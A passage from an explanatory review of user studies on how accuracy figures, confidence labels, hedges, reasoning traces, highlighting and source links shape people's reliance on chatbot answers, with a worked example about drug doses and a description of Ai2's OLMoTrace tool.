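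To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues used their data to predict which questions people would choose to give each model. Larger models did better when mistakes were minor, but worse when mistakes were serious, because people became too sure of the largest models after using them briefly. The choices were predicted and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is evidence of a risk but not of how large it is today. The researchers suggest interfaces that show people where a model does well.

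Experience may not remove the problem. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict more accurately. Economic choices have no single right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about factual claims.

### Telling people how accurate an adviser is

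*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest disclosure, a single accuracy figure. It used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and chose, for each transcript, whether to keep their own answer or switch. Participants earned $3 if their final answer for one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

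The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers selected transcripts so that one, two or three of the five guesses were right. Half the participants learned this score before they decided, but none learned which guesses were right.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy shown | Switched to the AI's answer | Change from own first guesses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points | 26% |
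| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | +10 | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | +10 | 46% |

Without the accuracy figures, people switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. In every group, they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. They switched less when they learned that it was right only 20% or 40% of the time. Learning that it was right 60% of the time, as they already expected, made no significant difference.

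When people knew the worst adviser's accuracy, switching fell from 22% to 14%. This is firmer evidence that the figure changed what people did than the accuracy results, from which Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the adviser's harm. People who didn't know the figure fell from about 31% correct on their first guesses to 26%, while people who did know it stayed at about 25%. Final accuracy was almost the same in the two groups because the group that later saw the figure happened to start with worse guesses.

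With the best AI adviser, people scored 46 to 48% whether or not they knew how accurate it was, although they would have scored 60% by copying all its answers. Their confidence in their own guesses averaged about 60% on these transcripts, but only about 37% of the guesses were right. They thought they were about as good as the AI, so to see a reason to switch to its answers, they needed a correct accuracy figure for themselves as well as for the AI.

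Since the researchers set the AI's accuracy, the effect of an adviser with 20% accuracy doesn't depend on how good GPT-4 was. But people's expectations of AI may well have changed since 2024. Someone who now expects 95% accuracy would consider 60% low and might stop using an adviser that is still much more accurate than she is.

### Choosing between systems

People can also use accuracy figures to decide which system to ask. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. One of the three tasks was spotting fake hotel reviews. They varied how many of the systems were poor and what participants could learn about the systems.

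Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. The data-quality score indicated how well the system's performance would carry over to new cases. A similar gap can exist between a model's benchmark results and its performance on a user's own questions. Some participants saw neither score, and some saw only the accuracy score. Another group, in the market with the most poor systems, saw both.

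Without accuracy scores, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. Showing the scores helped them avoid poor systems but did not change how often they handed a decision to AI. It improved their decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though the improvement shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

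Participants who saw both scores had almost all the information they needed, and they avoided the poor systems. Yet they handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over all of them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may partly explain this. Overconfidence could also have contributed, as it seems to have done with the game-show transcripts.

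Erlei and colleagues argue from these results that simple, usable disclosure may do more good than complete disclosure. Their evidence is limited because they tested full disclosure only in the market with the most poor systems. With full disclosure, people there performed as well on average as people who saw only accuracy in the market with the fewest poor systems, but the two groups differed in both market and disclosure. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people can use even an incomplete figure to choose a system. Chatbot users make that choice only occasionally, when they pick an app or a subscription, and they still have to decide which answers to believe.

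### Accuracy on similar cases

An accuracy figure can help with that decision only if it differs from one answer to the next. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared one overall figure with separate figures for groups of similar cases. This is the closest any of these experiments came to showing accuracy by subject.

The researchers' AI used details such as education, age and working hours to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000, and it was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second program, a decision tree, to find where the AI went wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the researchers calculated how often the AI had been right for each group. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

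The experiment's 272 participants each made 10 practice decisions and 40 paid ones, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on 8 of the paid cases. The researchers chose these so that four came from groups where the AI did worse than usual, which should have warned people, and four from groups where it did better than usual, which should have wrongly reassured them.

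The table compares people who saw accuracy figures with people who saw only the AI's predictions. A number above 1 means the accuracy figures raised the odds of following the AI. The middle and last columns both cover wrong predictions, the middle for groups where the AI's accuracy was below 80% and the last for groups where it was above 80%.

| Figures shown | AI right | AI wrong, weak group | AI wrong, strong group |
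|---|---|---|---|
| 80% overall | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| 80% overall and accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The single accuracy figure raised users' odds of following the AI by about a third, whether the AI was right or wrong. Only the increase for right predictions was statistically significant, but the two estimates are so close that there is no sign the figure helped users tell right predictions from wrong ones. That is to be expected, since the figure was the same for every prediction.

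The group accuracy figures more than doubled the odds that users followed correct predictions. They nearly halved the odds that users followed wrong predictions for groups on which the AI performed poorly, but nearly doubled those odds for groups on which it performed well. Any accuracy figure below 100% has this last drawback. If users see that a model is right about 96% of geography questions, they will also be more willing to accept its wrong answers to the other 4%.

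How much this matters depends on what share of the errors are in the areas where the AI is strong. Behzad and colleagues put half the errors in the AI's strong groups. In the running example, only 2 of the model's 20 errors are in geography and 18 are in the doses, so the subject figures would mislead the user about a tenth of the errors. If a model were nearly as accurate in one subject as in another, that share would be much higher, and the figures would help users little.

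The better discrimination did not lead to much better decisions. People working alone were right 78.0% of the time, those who saw only the AI's predictions 79.0%, those who also saw its overall accuracy figure 79.6%, and those who saw accuracy figures for similar people 81.5%. The last group did significantly better than people working alone, but its 2.5-point lead over people who saw only predictions could be due to chance. Copying the AI every time would have scored 80%, so there was not much room to improve.

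### Stated accuracy and people's own experience

Stated accuracy shapes reliance by setting a general expectation of a system, according to Yao (2026) in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, citing *Algorithm Appreciation or Aversion* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025). Users usually keep using a model after seeing its accuracy figure, and may then notice mistakes and find that it falls short of that expectation.

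In De Jong's (2020) thesis, *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion*, people estimated quantities, such as the number of M&M's in a vase, with an algorithm's estimate as a suggestion. One group first learned how the algorithm worked and how accurate it was. In both experiments, this group relied less on the algorithm after seeing it make large errors. They seem to have trusted the stated accuracy and then lost that trust when an estimate fell outside the range they had been given. Because the group learned about the algorithm's workings and its accuracy together, we can't tell how much the accuracy information contributed.

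A percentage is especially easy to misread because users may take a single error as evidence that the figure is false. A model with 96% accuracy should be wrong about once in 25 answers. A developer could reduce users' disappointment by stating the expected number of errors next to the percentage. Users who ask chatbots for facts may instead keep trusting a figure that is too high, because they don't notice many of the errors.

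People may also need to know how accurate they are themselves. In three experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants an algorithm's accuracy and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. Participants who could compare the two tended to rely on the algorithm selectively. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) reports a similar result. Showing people the accuracy of both algorithmic and human forecasts can eliminate the effects of feedback on which they prefer. This supports the explanation that people underused the 60% adviser because they knew its accuracy but overestimated their own.

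### Why the results differ

A single accuracy figure lowered reliance in the game-show experiment and raised it in the income experiment, most likely because of what people expected beforehand. Participants expected the game-show AI to be 60% accurate, well above the disclosed figures of 20% and 40%, while the 80% figure may have reassured people who were unsure about the income predictions. Behzad and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach as showing that people trust an AI more when they see a high accuracy figure, which fits this pattern. So the same disclosure can correct overreliance among users who expected higher accuracy and underreliance among those who expected lower.

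The experiments also differed in feedback. Participants in the income experiment could work out the AI's accuracy from their practice cases, so they had less to learn from the stated figure. The game-show participants received no results until the end, so they could learn about the AI's quality only from the disclosure. Stated figures therefore probably matter most when people can't easily check the outcome, as with many factual questions. Payment is less likely to explain the different results, because both experiments rewarded correct answers.

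The experiments agree more closely on discrimination. A single figure for one system changed how much people relied on it, while figures for several systems or groups of cases helped people decide which system to use or when to follow the AI. Erlei's participants picked better systems when shown figures for ten of them, and Behzad's followed the AI more often on the kinds of people it judged well. The figures in both experiments didn't help people with differences that the figures didn't cover.

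### From these tasks to factual questions

Apart from Vafa and colleagues' survey, which measured only beliefs, none of these experiments asked people to judge a chatbot's factual claims. Participants chose between the AI's answer and their own guess about a contestant or a person's income. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty usually has no guess and would otherwise look it up. Accuracy figures might be more useful to her. Overconfidence kept participants from using a good adviser, but a user with no answer of her own has little to be overconfident about. If the figure were low, she would also turn to a source that is probably right, whereas the game-show participants could only fall back on guesses that were usually wrong.

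Other differences could make an accuracy figure less influential in a chat. The advisers in these experiments gave verdicts without explanations, while a chatbot gives a fluent answer with reasons and details. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read such explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. We don't know whether a percentage displayed above the chat would outweigh that impression.

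The figures in the experiments were also unusually relevant. Bhattacharya and colleagues told people the AI's score on the five transcripts in front of them, and Behzad and colleagues kept the AI's error rate on the paid cases at the advertised 20%. Published accuracy figures come from a tester's questions, which are often much harder than a user's. The experiments show that people respond to accuracy figures, so a badly chosen figure is a hazard. If people cut their reliance as readily after reading that a model got 60% of a set of expert questions right, they might reject many good answers to ordinary questions.

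### The missing comparison

None of these studies showed chatbot users a model's accuracy by subject and then measured which factual answers they accepted. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to see different accuracy figures with the same chatbot answers, much as Bo and colleagues did with their disclaimer.

Suppose each participant reads 25 of a model's answers about geography, 24 of them correct, and 25 about drug doses, 16 of them correct. For each answer, participants state how likely it is to be correct, then accept it, reject it or pay a small amount to check it. One group sees no accuracy figures, a second is told that the model is right 80% of the time overall, and a third is told that it is right 96% of the time on geography and 64% on doses. These figures should come from a separate set of questions of similar difficulty, as a developer's figures would.

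The group without figures matters because many people may already suspect that a chatbot is less accurate about doses than about capitals. If they do, showing figures for each subject will add less than in the running example, where the user began with the same belief about both. The group with one figure shows whether any change comes from the subject breakdown or simply from seeing a number. The researchers should calculate the AUC for geography and doses separately as well as together, because an improvement within a subject would mean that the figures had made people read the answers more carefully.

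The trial would need to record both beliefs and actions, because the figures could improve one without the other. One example is the user who is 90% confident in everything and checks an answer only when her confidence falls below 75%. Participants in the multi-task experiment moved about half as far as they should have when they saw the AI's results. If she moved halfway towards the published figures, she would be 93% confident in geography and 77% confident in doses. Her AUC would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, the same as if she had fully believed the figures, because she would now rank every geography answer above every dose. But she would still accept all the doses, because 77% is above her threshold, and would lose just as much as before. She would start checking doses only if she moved at least 58% of the way to their published figure.

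This problem may be smaller than it seems, because people may adopt a stated figure more readily than they learn from a series of results. If they don't, a developer could relate the figure to the user's decision. For example, a note next to a dose could tell the user that about one in three of the model's answers to questions like this one is wrong. Researchers could show that wording to a fourth group to test whether it leads more people to check.

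## Confidence and reasoning shown with each answer

A user who knows only that the model gets 64% of drug doses right has to check all 50 doses it gives her, even though 32 are correct. To check fewer, she needs information about each dose. A developer can show the model's confidence in each answer or reasoning in support of that answer. Either might help her find the wrong doses, but it might also persuade her to accept them.

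### Where a confidence figure comes from

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to estimate a model's confidence, along with newer methods that examine its internal workings.

One way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, it might give the letter A a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters 0.20 between them, with the rest going to other words. Rescaling the four letters to add up to 1 gives a confidence in A of 0.75. Free answers are harder, because "3 July" and "July 3rd" are the same date but split the probability. For these, Steyvers and colleagues had the model give an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of the two replies:

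$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. It also misses common mistakes that the model has learned, because the model will repeat them every time.

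The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. It may reply with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found such statements less accurate than confidence read from the model's probabilities.

All three depend on what the model learned in training, so measures of confidence and consistency did little better than chance at detecting facts that had changed since a model's cutoff.

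### When the signal is worth showing

Suppose the developer labels each of the 50 doses "high confidence" or "low confidence", with these results:

| Label | Right doses | Wrong doses | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Low confidence | 8 | 12 | 40% |

The high label appears on 75% of the right doses and 33% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that a dose is right by 2.25. The user accepts an answer when she thinks it has at least a 75% chance of being right, so she accepts the 30 doses with the high label and checks the other 20. Her total loss is 44 (20 for the checks and 24 for the six errors she misses), slightly less than the 50 for checking every dose. The label's AUC is 0.71, near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues report for real confidence scores.

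Now suppose the developer puts the high label on half the right doses and half the wrong ones. Doses with either label are then right 64% of the time, so she should ignore the labels and check every dose. If she trusts the labels instead, she accepts 25 doses, nine of which are wrong, and checks the other 25, for a loss of 61. A confidence label that is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones is worse than no label if people act on it.

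### What people infer from ordinary explanations

Most chatbots don't display a confidence figure, so users have to judge from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 American adults do this. Participants read a question, the model's answer and usually an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers took the model's own confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

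The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They measure it by comparing how far each departs from the model's actual accuracy. They define the discrimination gap as the difference between how well people and the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUC.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
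|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, so it contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers on it.

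The researchers then varied the explanations for 179 of the participants. Each response began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in an answer when the model said it was surer, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

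Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a rough sign of quality. They also offer two guesses about why models write convincing explanations for low-confidence answers. Training on people's ratings may favour detailed text, and a model that has already produced an answer may continue with whatever best supports it.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The last column of the table estimates what would happen if a model said "not sure" only when its confidence was low. Nobody in the experiment used such a model. The researchers had varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, so they based the estimate only on judgments in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match at confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

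Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The discrimination gap shrank by about a third for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o and two-thirds for GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o, which had been somewhat underconfident, people's estimates ended up better calibrated than the model's own.

These figures are slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, still better than the 0.59 and 0.26 for ordinary explanations. However, the method may underestimate the benefit. Participants saw hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was right, and people who used a model with reliable hedges might learn to take more notice of them.

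Participants' beliefs improved when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Someone who can look up the answer is better able to act on that doubt.

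### Hedges when people can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which the researchers placed without regard to whether the answer was right.

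| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 78% | 68% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedge had a statistically significant effect. Two features of the experiment explain how a hedge with no information in it could raise accuracy by nine points. The AI was wrong half the time, so people gained by relying on it less. They could also check its answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

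Searching corrects wrong answers more often than it spoils right ones. Within that group, the hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92% to 89% where the AI was right, and raised it from 44% to 52% where the AI was wrong. These exploratory estimates are imprecise, but if they held for other systems, hedges placed at random would reduce people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Kim and colleagues' hedge therefore worked much like a general warning. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to hedges, but it doesn't show how much better they would do if hedges appeared mainly on wrong answers.

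The first-person hedge also lowered people's average intention to use the system to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

### Labels that point the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence of the harm a misleading label can do. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one, saw advice from a simulated AI with a high, medium or low confidence label, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

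The researchers call a confidence label calibrated if it is high on right advice or low on wrong advice. On the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where the label was high on wrong advice or low on right advice, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five puzzles had medium labels.

Misleading labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. The researchers' index of how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice was 0.46 when the advice had a high label and 0.14 when it had a low one. Their index of how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.53 with a high label and about 6 with a low one. A study of overreliance alone would have missed the great harm done by low labels on right advice.

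Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, which is not the usual meaning. A model that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense can still be wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives 80% confidence. In the dose example, 14 of the 50 labels would count as miscalibrated by this definition, six of them high labels on wrong doses and eight low labels on right ones. The 20-point gain therefore comes from cases in which the label happened to be helpful, and no real system could give helpful labels on every answer. Every participant also saw the same label on a given puzzle, so some of the gain may come from differences between the puzzles.

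### Labels and percentages under a single answer

The largest experiment on confidence labels found a much smaller effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug to 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About four-fifths of them saw a sign of the model's confidence, which was either a high or low label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a sentence in the answer such as "Plant experts agree", shown with sources.

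People rated answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. The difference is statistically reliable but covers less than 4% of the scale. No form of the signal affected these ratings reliably more than another. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment can't show whether accurate signals help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

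People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on their own. In the same comparison, right answers had an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so correctness affected the ratings no more than an arbitrary label did. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

The experiment's design may explain why the labels mattered less than the hedges did in the other experiments. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could compare a confident answer with an unconfident one. Participants saw a screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think about the label. A chatbot user who sees high-confidence labels on most answers and then a low-confidence one might react more strongly.

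Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, all under 30, and found that they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If an answer with ten claims is labelled 85% confident, a reader who takes that as the share that is accurate will expect an error or two, while one who assumes the system has already checked the answer will see no need to look for errors.

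Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced slightly lower trust than verbal labels. Labels can also be ambiguous, and Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence while another treated it as medium. A developer could avoid both problems by describing the model's record, for example "About 8 in 10 answers with this label are right."

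In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question. Yet asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked the chatbot's answers. They more often searched the web or looked at the sources it gave.

### Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it

A single label does not suit a long answer, because most of the claims may be right and one or two wrong. Developers can mark the doubtful parts instead. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 208 people in total. In the first, IBM employees saw an answer about Beyoncé's films, which the researchers had written to be about half false, beside a reliable source text. The researchers compared designs that coloured every phrase from red for false to green for true, coloured only the doubtful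 parts, or added numerical scores.

Participants preferred colouring every phrase, and said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did. It also increased their trust in the system, even though half the answer was still false. They may have trusted it more because it seemed able to identify its errors, which would be reasonable if it really could. But the researchers had set the scores by hand, so the colours were always right. Participants gave only ratings, so the experiments don't show whether people accepted fewer false claims. Other evidence on highlighting is mixed. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, it led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertainty lowered trust.

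Developers can also remove doubtful text or make it vaguer. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 people AI-written biographies in one of five forms. The researchers left the text unchanged, highlighted the doubtful parts, highlighted the reliable parts, replaced the doubtful parts with a mark, or made the doubtful parts vaguer. For example, "moved to Paris in 1950" could become "moved to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the biographies more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer than in the other three forms, and they didn't think the answers were any worse.

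One explanation is that people expect a speaker not to say things she believes are false. Do and Geyer mention an earlier experiment in which programmers were puzzled that an AI would highlight its own mistakes when it could have left them out. Another explanation is that the edited answers deserved more trust because they were more accurate than the originals. Human annotators had found the errors, and the researchers had checked the rewritten sentences.

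Hiding works less well when the detector makes mistakes. If the developer in the dose example hid every low-confidence dose, the user would see 30 doses, 80% of them right, and could justifiably trust them more than the original 50. But she would lose eight right doses, and the six wrong ones still shown would look as reliable as the rest. She would also have to look up the 20 missing doses, so her loss would be the same 44 as with the labels. The main difference is that labels let her decide how much risk to take, while hiding leaves that decision to the developer. She has even less say if the developer substitutes a vague sentence without marking it, because she may not realise that anything has been removed.

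In long answers, users also need help deciding which doubtful claims to check first, and neither colours nor percentages solve this problem. Mei and colleagues built a system that groups and ranks the doubtful claims, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a small trial, 18 people with limited time to check an answer used their effort better with this system than with confidence cues alone.

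### Showing the model's reasoning

Many current models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Some developers show users this passage, known as a reasoning trace, and others show a summary. Researchers have found that traces often leave out what influenced the answer, though users may read them as a record of how the model reached it. As with other disclosures, the effect of showing traces on users' judgment needs testing.

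Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The questions were science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and were meant to be too hard for participants to solve. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers.

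| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures support the claim about one-sided arguments, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not the claim about traces. Traces increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw them made as many correct judgments as people who saw arguments on both sides.

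Both traces and arguments for and against reduced underreliance, but only the arguments clearly reduced overreliance too. They are therefore the better choice when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

The study also measured what it calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer, but was still between 41% and 44% in each group that also saw an explanation.

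People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases, and the trace least often, in 57%. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that a reader can't follow may be a sign that the answer is wrong, but it may also just mean that the problem is harder.

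### When a reader can use an explanation

Experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an explanation's value depends on whether the reader can test it. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions out of ten.

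| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% |
| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% |
| AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% |

The explanation improved both figures. Participants who saw it answered 73% of the questions correctly, more than the AI did alone. The probabilities gave no overall benefit. People could check the explanation against the passage, which contained everything they needed to find a flaw.

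The results were different for visual puzzles in which people had to find a pattern's missing panel. In a group of 27 people, accuracy was 50% after they saw the AI's answer and 49% after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose. In a second experiment with these puzzles, people who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

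Factual questions vary in the same way. If a model explains a drug dose by multiplying a patient's weight by an amount per kilogram, the user can check the multiplication and may notice that the weight is wrong, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the amount per kilogram is right. If the model says that someone's birthday is 3 July, a longer explanation gives her nothing she can check without another source. An argument against the answer might still help if it mentioned a competing date, since she would then know what to look up.

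## Sources and citations

Many chatbots now link to sources for their answers, usually with a number after the sentence. These links make answers easier to check because users don't have to search for a source themselves. A link may also make users more confident in the answer before they open it.

These two effects work against each other. As before, she should check a claim when the expected loss from accepting it, $(1-p)L$, exceeds the effort $c$ of checking it. Suppose she is 90% confident in each of the 100 answers in the running example, and acting on a wrong answer still loses her 4. Accepting an answer then carries an expected loss of 0.4. Without links, a check takes an effort of 1, so she accepts every answer and loses 80. If links reduce that effort to 0.25, she checks every answer and loses 25 in total. But if just seeing the links raises her confidence to 95%, the expected loss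 per answer falls to 0.2, so she stops checking and loses 80 again.

The calculation assumes that the linked page would expose any error, and that depends partly on how the link got there.

### How a link gets into an answer

Many systems search before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's input. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews both use it. A link to a retrieved page shows that the model had the text when it wrote the answer, but the model may have misreported the page, and the page itself may be wrong. The legal research tools described earlier searched real databases of cases and still hallucinated.

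Other systems write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Gemini's "double-check response" feature, for example, highlights parts of a finished answer and shows similar results from Google Search. A link added this way shows only that a page on the subject exists, not how the model arrived at its answer. If the page confirms the claim, though, it is as good evidence as a page found beforehand. One risk is that searching for an answer's wording will favour pages that use the same words, including pages that make the same mistake.

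When a model writes a reference from memory, the document may not exist, and the invented reference can look just like a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted cases invented by an AI system.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

Claims that a model makes from memory come from its training data, so a developer could try to show users the training documents behind them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes both its OLMo models and the data it trains them on, has built a tool for this. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

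1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keep the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Give each stretch $s$ a score by multiplying together the frequencies $f(t)$ of its tokens in the training data:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{t \in s} f(t)$$

3. Keep the stretches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
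4. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch, and merge any overlaps.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

The largest model covered was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. To search this data quickly, the researchers sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. In their tests, an average answer had 458 tokens, so the tool kept about 23 stretches of text, and the trace took 4.5 seconds.

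A match shows only that the words occur in the training data, not that they are true. For example, the phrase "the Great Wall is visible from space" would match a document that says "it is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from space". A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same fact from many paraphrases that the tool doesn't show. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer, or as citations or supporting evidence for it.

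Ai2 nevertheless announced the tool as a way to fact-check answers, and the paper lists fact-checking as a use. In its example, the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool finds the same words in a training document, and the user follows a link to the original web page. Checking a claim this way is reasonable as long as the user judges it by the page and not by the highlighting. The documents also vary in relevance. When GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

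A missing match proves little, because changing a few words is enough to prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on copied code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

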